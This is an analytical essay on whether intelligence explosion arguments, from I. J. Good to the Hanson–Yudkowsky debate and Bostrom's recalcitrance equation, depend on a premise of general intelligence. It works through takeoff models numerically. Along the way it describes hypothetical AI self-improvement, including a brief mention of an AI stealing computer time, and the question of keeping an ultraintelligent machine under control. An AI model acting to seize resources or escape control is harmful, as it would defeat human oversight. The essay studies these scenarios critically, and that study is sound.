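# General intelligence as a premise of intelligence explosion arguments, from Good to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

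## What did Good argue, and where does his argument assume general intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design smarter machines, which design still smarter ones, until they far surpass human ability. Some writers call it the singularity. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as a claim that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate, and that they will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them.

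Intelligence explosion arguments treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. Intelligence might be one broad capacity that a designer could raise as a whole. Or the word might refer to many separate skills and a large stock of knowledge, which someone would have to build up piece by piece. General intelligence is a capacity that works across many kinds of task, including new ones, as opposed to skill at one task. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have defended versions of the explosion argument in which something like general intelligence grows. The economist Robin Hanson, in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008, emphasized separate skills and accumulated knowledge. The argument goes back to a few sentences by the statistician I. J. Good.

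### Good's paper

I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most of his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) concerns memory, meaning and brain cells, and his argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

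Good (1959) had said much the same a few years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM. He supposed that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million, and wrote that an explosion would then "clearly occur". He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Good doesn't explain in either text why the explosion would follow "clearly" or "unquestionably".

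Good thought that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand the human brain, or human thought, better than anyone then did. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. He took his account of the brain from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons that are active together. Good added smaller groups, which stay active for some seconds after the large one breaks up and so link one thought to the next. He thought a network with the right settings and suitable senses and limbs would learn from reward and punishment as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. He expected most of the difficulty to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, because a baby's first grasp of objects and sounds struck him as more remarkable than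 anything it learns later.

Good also distinguished general skill from stored knowledge. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, but he thought such a win would mean little. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes "parrot learning" of openings useless without changing the general principles of the game. He clearly thought a mind needs both skill and knowledge, since he also wanted his machine to have a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system.

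### Three assumptions

Step by step, the argument of 1965 runs like this:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine therefore designs machines better than any person does.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
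6. Machine intelligence therefore rises until it has left human intelligence far behind.

The steps depend on three assumptions. The first, *breadth*, is that the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. The second, *self-application*, is that machine design is one of those activities. The third, *returns*, is that each gain in design ability produces a further gain large enough for the process to continue.

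Self-application already assumes broad competence, though it looks like the safest step. Designing a computer is certainly intellectual, but it involves many kinds of work. Good's own account of how one might design an intelligent machine draws on neurophysiology, probability theory, linguistics and library science, and calls for a great deal of experiment. A machine that took over the job would have to be competent at all of this.

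There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine could design better machines than people do without designing one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can improve on that best, it can improve on itself. This works if "people" means the same thing throughout, but Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, and he expected the machine to come only after many people had talked about it and others had built small versions. A machine might therefore outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of what engineers achieve together.

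Good includes breadth in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine without arguing for it, and a definition cannot show that any machine will meet it. The nearest he comes to an argument is his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if such a machine could be built, it seemed "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could exhibit ultraintelligence. He treats intelligence here as something money can increase, so that doubling the spending raises every ability past the human level together. He offers no calculation. Elsewhere he supposes that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components and a carelessly designed one of 10¹³ might do equally well, which suggests that he held such figures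 loosely.

Steps 3 to 5 of Good's argument mention only the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people at that and nothing else could start the process, if such a machine is possible. After many rounds, there would be machines far better than people at designing machines, but they might not be any good at medicine, politics or war. The argument therefore needs breadth to conclude that machines would surpass human intelligence as a whole.

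### The g factor, which Good does not mention

Readers who know some psychology may suppose that Good meant the g factor. When people take tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic, memory for digits and the rotation of shapes, those who do well on one test tend to do better than average on the others, so the scores on each pair of tests are positively correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman concluded that there "really exists a something", which he provisionally called general intelligence (quoted in *Human intelligence as a psychologist sees it*, a set of lecture slides by Radev, 2017).

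Factor analysis turns the pattern into numbers. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i*, measured in standard units, is

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

where g is one number for each person, λ_i (the "loading") is the weight that the test gives to g, and e_i is whatever belongs to that test alone. If the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 will correlate at 0.48, and g will account for 64 per cent of the variation in scores on one and 36 per cent on the other. The analyst works backwards, from the table of correlations to the loadings that best reproduce it.

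The calculation describes how people differ from one another. If better schooling raised everybody's score on every test by ten points, the correlations and the loadings would not change. The calculation also doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Researchers still disagree about whether the correlations come from a single property of brains or from many causes, such as health and education, that each affect several abilities.

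Good's 1965 paper does not mention the g factor, Spearman, factor analysis or IQ. The closest it comes to defining intelligence is a passing remark that people sometimes define it as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. The phrase "general intelligence" appears in his 1959 lecture, but only in the observation that removing part of a person's cortex tends to reduce it. Good had a theory of how brains work, but not of why test scores correlate. Even if he had drawn on psychometrics, a factor derived from differences among people cannot by itself show that a machine's abilities will rise together.

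### "Unquestionably", and Chalmers's repair

Good makes his assumption about returns with the word "unquestionably." Yudkowsky (2013) remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned it, and he considers the size of the returns the key issue. Chalmers had already named the assumption and identified exactly where it enters the argument.

Chalmers recasts the argument as a proof by induction, in which each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. Enough such steps lead to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The proof depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

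Good's premise that machines "could design even better machines" is too weak to yield an explosion, because the gains could shrink with each generation. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

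Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail because intelligence may have an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems may not be better designers, a possibility Good rules out by definition. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, one can almost always rescale that measure, for instance by taking logarithms, so that it fails. Chalmers therefore requires a measure that agrees well enough with our intuitive one.

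He defends the thesis with an example about humans. The difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person is fairly small, he suggests, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage can have large effects. It is weaker evidence for a chain of such effects, because Turing's computer did not go on to design a better one. Turing also had years of mathematical training that the average person lacks, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to a broad capacity.

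Chalmers also sees that many people doubt there is a single thing called intelligence, and he offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume there is. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. His example for G is programming ability, and H can be any reasoning ability we care about. This version needs two premises.

The first premise is that G amplifies itself. People can create a system that programs better than they do, and whenever one system in the resulting line is better than another by some ratio, the best programmer the first could create is better than the best the second could create by at least the same ratio. If people build a machine with δ times their own programming ability, where δ is greater than 1, that machine can build one at least δ times as good as the best that people could have built, and therefore at least δ times as good as itself. After *n* rounds,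 programming ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

The other premise is that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to bring it about. This can hold even if H rises much more slowly than G. If programming ability grew by 10 per cent a generation, and a hundredfold rise in scientific reasoning required a thousandfold rise in programming ability, the rise in scientific reasoning would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if the two rose in proportion.

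This improves on Good's argument because it doesn't require a single quantity of intelligence or assume at the outset a machine that surpasses people at everything. The correlations need to hold in only one type of system, not in all possible minds. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judged the version with programming ability more plausible than Bostrom's own formulation.

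This argument assumes returns as much as the earlier one did, because its first premise restates the proportionality thesis with programming ability in place of intelligence. Programming ability may also combine separate skills. MIRI suggests that it could divide into searching for code that meets given requirements and testing the code found. If one of these skills stops improving, it can hold back the other.

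The need for breadth has also moved, from the definition of the machine to the link between G and H. If "programming ability" means the narrow skill of writing correct code to a specification, it is easier to believe that machines will soon far exceed us at it, but harder to see why their grasp of biology or diplomacy should improve with it. If it means the ability to write a program for any purpose, the link is much more credible, but the ability then already includes a good deal of general intelligence. Chalmers's partial answer is that a superb programmer need not be a good scientist itself, so long as it can create a program that is. But the programmer would still need some way to tell good science from bad, whether through its own understanding, experiments or people.

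He calls the extent of these correlations a substantive open question, and grants that those found among people may not hold in artificial systems. MIRI defends the argument but sees no obvious reason to expect that any single number would be as informative about general AI systems, especially early ones, as g is about people. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superhuman at chess but had no ability at most other things, so a single figure for its "overall intelligence" would not convey either fact.

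## How did Yudkowsky and Bostrom turn intelligence into something that can grow?

Anyone who says intelligence will grow a hundredfold needs some idea of what is growing. Good left this mostly open, and Chalmers asked only for a measure that agrees well enough with intuition. Yudkowsky defined intelligence and proposed a way of thinking about the returns on improving it, while Bostrom gave an equation for how fast it grows.

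### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. By optimization power, he means the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steers a chess game toward positions where it wins, while Garry Kasparov tries to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection also has this power, since it produces DNA that is far better at replicating than a random string. A process that reliably lands in the best millionth of the possibilities has more optimization power than one that lands in the best tenth.

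"Cross-domain" brings in generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Engineers can also learn new fields, which Deep Blue could not.

The definition dates from a blog post of 28 October 2008. The word "efficient" in it separates people from natural selection, which also works across many domains but needs far more time and computation than an engineer does. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a page for people rereading Yudkowsky's posts, summarises the efficiency step as dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the earlier optimization that went into the system.

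Under this definition, a system can become more intelligent by hitting narrower targets, working in more fields, or using less computation. The definition provides no way to weigh these improvements against each other. If a chess program doubles its efficiency but learns no other game, it has improved in one respect, but we can't calculate how much its intelligence has risen.

Yudkowsky warns that the definition may not suit the question of an intelligence explosion. He devised it for other work, and the narrowness of a target doesn't correspond to much that we can observe in history. He also thinks a definition can assume a theory. If early scientists asking why fire is hot had defined fire as the release of phlogiston, their definition would have been part of a wrong answer. He prefers to pose the question using a deliberately vague description, the "smartish stuff coming out of brains"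 that can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks what a system gains by using its thinking to improve its ability to think. It can obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more thinking, which it can invest in the same way again. Yudkowsky calls the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

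Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics to describe how intelligence could grow. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. He says he is not arguing by analogy. He describes three cases, which he treats as points on a spectrum.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose an AI invests work *w* in itself and gets back only log₁₀(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the return is 3. Reinvesting that return brings the total work to 1,003 and the return to 3.0013, and further rounds add practically nothing.

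If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they gain. AIs would join them and gradually speed up growth, but no single AI would matter much compared with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

The "intelligence explosion" proper requires *k* well above 1 and returns that arrive quickly. The first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI gets its returns promptly if it can rewrite its own code, or buy or steal time on more computers, but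 not if it has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends a high *k* mainly by appealing to human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and a mind might find it easier or harder to redesign itself. He leaves the value of *k* as an open problem.

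Yudkowsky argues that the process could start without Good's ultraintelligent machine. If an explosion is possible at all, he thinks, an AI that matched a very fast John von Neumann, working on many lines of research at once, would be enough to start it. Such a machine might be excellent at computer science but not very good at charming or manipulating people. He estimates that the threshold is well below that level but far above an improved optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running such a compiler on itself repeatedly does not produce an explosion.

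### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), writes the rate of growth as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is optimization power, by which Bostrom means the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system smarter. (Yudkowsky uses the term to mean the ability to steer the future.) R is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying more effort.

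Bostrom expects optimization power (O) to rise in two stages. When a machine reaches roughly human level, its promise will attract more researchers, money and computers. Later the machine may pass the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

He also gives reasons why R may be low at this stage, though it is high for most ways of improving human thinking, such as better diet or better-run organisations. A project could buy more computers and run more copies of the program. It could also add content, meaning knowledge and specialised skills as distinct from the program's basic architecture. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, might read the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks.

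He is less sure about algorithms. Human-level AI might need only one more insight, and the machine could far surpass people as soon as somebody found it. Or a machine might contain both specialised problem-solvers and a general-purpose reasoner, and use whichever gives the better answer. While the reasoner is the weaker part, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised problem-solvers, the whole machine improves at the reasoner's pace with no increase in effort. In this example, general intelligence is a component that engineers can work on separately, and the two sides disagree partly about whether such a component exists.

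Four simple cases show how much depends on R. They are illustrations in arbitrary units, and each starts from I = 1.

| Effort O | Recalcitrance R | Intelligence at time t | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + t | 4 |
| I | 1 | e^t | about 20 |
| I | 1/I | 1/(1 − t) | already infinite at t = 1 |
| I | I | 1 + t | 4 |

In the last three rows, the machine puts all its intelligence into improving itself. If R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R falls as intelligence rises, intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time, so the model must break down before then. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine does no better than the fixed team of designers in the first row.

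In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works through the same three possibilities and some in between. When R rises more slowly than intelligence, growth still accelerates, but less than exponentially. For example, if R is the square root of I, intelligence reaches 6.25 at t = 3.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues against Bostrom by considering the case where recalcitrance rises, and objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. He also says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but this is wrong, since Bostrom says that improvements often get harder because the easiest come first, though some make later ones easier. Bostrom also grants that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

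The missing units matter because R depends on the scale, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis does. If constant effort doubles a system's score every year, R is falling, but it is constant if we measure intelligence by the logarithm of the score. Bostrom notes that we could calculate R if we knew the effort and the rate of improvement. But that would give us only past values of R, and a forecast requires its values at levels of intelligence that no machine has reached.

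Benthall tries to estimate R for one task, prediction, which he considers a part of intelligence in any field. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. Accuracy has a limit, and so does speed on given hardware. The only intelligent way for a system to improve its starting assumptions is to learn from data, which must come from outside the system. He concludes that rewriting its own algorithms will not improve a machine very much. But the limits might be far above human ability, and Bostrom's machine can also buy hardware and get data from the internet.

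### The 18-month example

Bostrom's own worked example ends in an explosion 18 months after the crossover. He supposes that outsiders apply a constant effort c and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Steady effort with exponential growth implies that R is falling as 1/I. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, and from then on

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

According to the book, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months. Solving the equation confirms the 7.5-month and 18-month figures. At 17.9 months capacity has grown only about 260-fold, but it reaches a thousandfold about two days later, so the error is harmless.

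The assumption about R is far more important. If R stops falling at the crossover and stays level, the system's intelligence only triples in 18 months, and a thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years. If R keeps falling but only outsiders work on improving the system, the same gain takes about fifteen years. The 18-month timetable therefore depends on both self-improvement and a continued fall in R. If R instead rose in proportion to intelligence from the crossover onward, a thousandfold gain would take more than two thousand years.

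Bostrom bases the 18-month doubling on Moore's law, the long-run trend for computing power per dollar to double about every 18 months, combined with advances in software. But the chip industry achieved that trend with growing numbers of people and factories, which is why Hoffman considers the evidence for falling recalcitrance ambiguous. Bostrom acknowledges the added people and factories in an endnote and suggests that progress in software may make up the difference. He offers the example only as an illustration. He thinks a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades, but he does not rule out the slower one.

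### Grace's doubts about a fast takeoff

The researcher Katja Grace (2014) set out Bostrom's case in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, and wrote, "I personally don't think it holds". She marked the equation as true by definition. The step she found most controversial was that rapid progress before the crossover will either be explosive by itself or soon lead to the crossover.

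She uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is tiny, and would be large only if Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and helped with most of the other things they do. A project that makes most of its own inputs must therefore be good at many kinds of work, or its work must need very few kinds of input. This makes the crossover harder to reach for a machine with one narrow skill.

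Grace also looked for evidence that more effort brings faster progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress she found were hardly related to funding, and some were almost straight lines. She checked only this one field and did not study it in depth. One objection to Bostrom's fast reader, raised in the discussion under her post, is that a machine would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so it would not have much left to read. This is much closer to how developers later built large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text from the start.

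Others expect recalcitrance to rise. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to make more than an informed guess.

### Does the argument need a single number?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) argues that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value. Davis expects Bostrom to reply that this is only a simplification, but he thinks the argument depends heavily on it. Without it, he argues, there is much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

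Davis uses the example of a scale that Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, which puts a mouse near one end and a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side at the other. Davis agrees that the two people are close together compared with the mouse. But he says it doesn't follow that a machine must cross the gap between them quickly, because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share. He says that brain size, memory and processing speed are proper quantities, but that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

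In a reply published on 6 February 2015, MIRI maintains that the single number is not essential. It cites an endnote to Bostrom's drawing of the scale, where he says that a profile of many abilities would serve as well. Bostrom also doubts that any familiar score would be informative. He writes that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might only have special-purpose tricks for intelligence tests.

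In place of one number, MIRI puts five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
3. Will gains in that ability speed up, or will they keep stalling?
4. Will the other abilities we care about rise with it, or lag far behind?
5. How fast will all this happen?

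None of these questions requires intelligence to be a single quantity, so the reply succeeds on that point. But Davis also complained about speed, which a list of questions doesn't settle.

Speed of thought is the best candidate for something that raises many abilities together. Davis remarks that running faster only saves time. MIRI answers that saving time is the danger, because AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Extra speed helps with everything a machine can already do by thought alone, but it does not supply skills the machine lacks. MIRI also grants that some discoveries might have to wait for people to build a particle accelerator.

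The fourth question can be tested with a model of two abilities, programming P and social skill S, which both start at 1:

dP/dt = P
dS/dt = bP

Programming skill, P, improves itself, and b measures how much it adds to social skill, S. At t = 3, P is about 20 whatever the value of b. If b is 0, S is still 1, so the machine has become much better at programming but no better with people. If b is 0.5, S is about 10.5. If b is 0.01, S is only 1.2, and it doesn't reach 10 until about t = 6.8, when P is around 900.

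Bostrom thus doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but his argument, like Chalmers's, requires that gains in the self-improving ability transfer to the other abilities. Neither his equation nor the reply to Davis shows how large b would be. Bostrom expects this transfer because he thinks a machine skilled enough at improving intelligence could build whatever modules it lacked, including ones for empathy and politics. He leaves open whether a machine could have some of these powers for long without acquiring the rest.

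The model also assumes, in Bostrom's favor, that each gain in programming keeps adding to social skill at the same rate. Some skills may need practice that better programming can't speed up. If a machine could learn about people only by dealing with them, and this held the growth of S to 0.5 per unit of time, S would be 2.5 at t = 3, however good a programmer the machine had become.

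## Why did Hanson hold that capability comes from many tools and much content?

Bostrom expects that a machine good enough at improving intelligence would build whatever other skills it lacks. Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubts that any one project could build so many skills faster than everyone else. He argued the point with Yudkowsky in blog posts, mostly in November and December 2008, and in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges.

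### What was in dispute

Hanson expected machines to eventually surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. Based on past trends, he also thought the world economy's growth rate might increase 100- to 1,000-fold within several years, sometime in the next century. But he expected many firms and machines to share in that growth, and denied that one small project would outgrow all the others.

Yudkowsky expected this and called it "foom". On 1 December 2008 he defined it as a fast, local increase in capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, though he later said that his argument would also work with a foom lasting two years. The AI would become far smarter than anything else and quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

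Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI could rewrite the algorithms it uses to think. Suppose someone asks an AI to improve a method of storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses that method. It can then install the better method in itself and tackle the next problem with an improved mind. Inventing science, by contrast, did not change people's brains. Yudkowsky thought that once a mind could work on itself, progress would either die out or accelerate sharply, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

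Hanson replied that new feedback loops are common, and that the dozens of factors that speed one another up in any economy usually add up to steady exponential growth. He counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate over the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He added that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to change it well. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he expected the real foom to begin only when an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do.

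Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. He reasoned that if changes to thinking itself matter most, writing and science should have caused the great jumps in growth. But few people could write when farming spread, and what they wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, because a real improvement may not show up in them. For example, wolves that hunt better but need more food may end up fewer in number. This defence is fair, but as Hanson pointed out, it leaves Yudkowsky's theory with less historical evidence.

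### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because most tools also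 depend on "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped people type up their ideas but did nothing for the hidden processes in the brain that produce ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also took most of its technology from outside. A group that creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 per cent better at creating it, speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent. Katja Grace later made a similar calculation about Google. Yudkowsky expected a different result if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the work that outsiders did.

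Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about machines that think for themselves. But Yudkowsky's answer, like Grace's example, implies that a project that doesn't rely on the outside world must be good at many kinds of work, perhaps including making chips.

### Cyc and the meaning of "content"

Hanson distinguished a mind's content (its small, modular features) from its architecture (its most important and least modular features). One architectural feature may matter more than one piece of content, but Hanson thought content matters more in total because a mind needs so much of it.

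Hanson drew this view largely from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules for making discoveries. It improved itself a little and then stopped. Lenat concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. He started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha described content as the bottleneck to achieving AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and Hanson replied that anyone who thought so should take Lenat's lesson from it seriously.

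Yudkowsky considered nearly everything in Cyc to be "fake knowledge", names that the program did not understand. His test was to replace every English word in an AI with a random symbol and see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and to check some simple sets of axioms for consistency. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if random symbols replaced every word they spoke or heard. But a person could still cook dinner or find the way home, and Cyc could do nothing comparable.

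Hanson admitted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense, and in 2011 he admitted that it still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. These explanations make the theory hard to refute, because anyone can offer them for any knowledgeable system that fails to learn.

Part of the dispute was about labels. Hanson counted as content both facts, such as the capital of France, and whatever helps a mind direct its attention, such as a baby's inborn expectations about which patterns matter. Yudkowsky counted some similar things, such as a tendency to look for causes, as architecture. But they also disagreed about how much knowledge a machine would need to get from people. Hanson thought it would need large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and that creating human-level intelligence "by just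 feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" was a fantasy. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could learn enough from a small group of programmers and later from a large pool of electronic data. He saw intelligence as "about being able to learn lots of things", rather than knowing them.

### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the power of architecture was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, and their brains have much the same layout as ours. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Yet he wrote that although you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain between them as one person, but together they can't do the work of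 a scientist.

He inferred that small changes in a mind's design can have enormous effects. There might even be a threshold, as when adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion, since several million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up.

Hanson answered that people got ahead by accumulating culture. Language let them pass on discoveries more precisely than chimpanzees could, and they had more use for those discoveries because they had free hands and lived across wider areas. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough to support it, but then it grows quickly, so people did not need a much better brain architecture. Chimpanzees could not catch up because useful genes rarely cross between species. Among people, inventions also spread by imitation, which has limited the advantage of whoever had them first.

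This is a good explanation of why a small difference between brains led to such a large difference in power. But the brain matters too, because chimpanzees raised among people still do not learn to talk and reason as children do. Some change in our ancestors' brains made human culture possible, as Hanson accepted. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a modest change of design can have huge consequences, but it doesn't follow that another such change is waiting to be found. Every AI project can already draw on human culture, so the next machine to learn from it would not gain the same advantage over its rivals.

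### No one place to improve

In February 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised. Anyone who could design an equally attractive city on cheap land elsewhere would make trillions, and each improvement would make further improvements more valuable. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities and use the profits to conquer the world, because cities work well by getting a great many details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on one another as a city's citizens do.

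The comparison with a city is less helpful to Hanson in two ways. Programmers can copy a program, change one part and test which version works better as often as they like, which nobody can do with New York. And if the parts of a mind depend so closely on one another, projects will find it hard to exchange them, but Hanson's case against a local explosion requires parts that move easily from one system to another.

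Hanson criticised the word "intelligence" more directly in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, and soon rules the world. He argued that the story sounds silly because betterness is only our name for many different things we like, and he thought intelligence was much the same. In his view, an intelligent thing has "a great many useful capabilities", and there is generally no quick way to improve them all.

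Hanson allowed one exception. If something is holding back many abilities at once, removing it can raise them all, as when a drug that clouds the mind wears off. This concession matters because Yudkowsky argued that human minds have such a handicap, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Hanson replied that every AI team has access to fast chips, so speed would not put one team ahead. His reply concerns locality and leaves open whether speed would help with every kind of thinking.

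By 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson described intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He wrote that a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good modules and that there is "no one place to improve it". He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

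Suppose a mind has 1,000 equally important modules and a project doubles the quality of ten of them. Their average quality across all 1,000 rises by 1 per cent. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is high, because 990 modules still need improving. But the average doesn't show whether improving one module makes it easier to improve the rest. If one of the ten is the skill of writing modules, the other 990 will improve faster. Hanson foresaw this objection and denied that any such single skill exists. He thought a project much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

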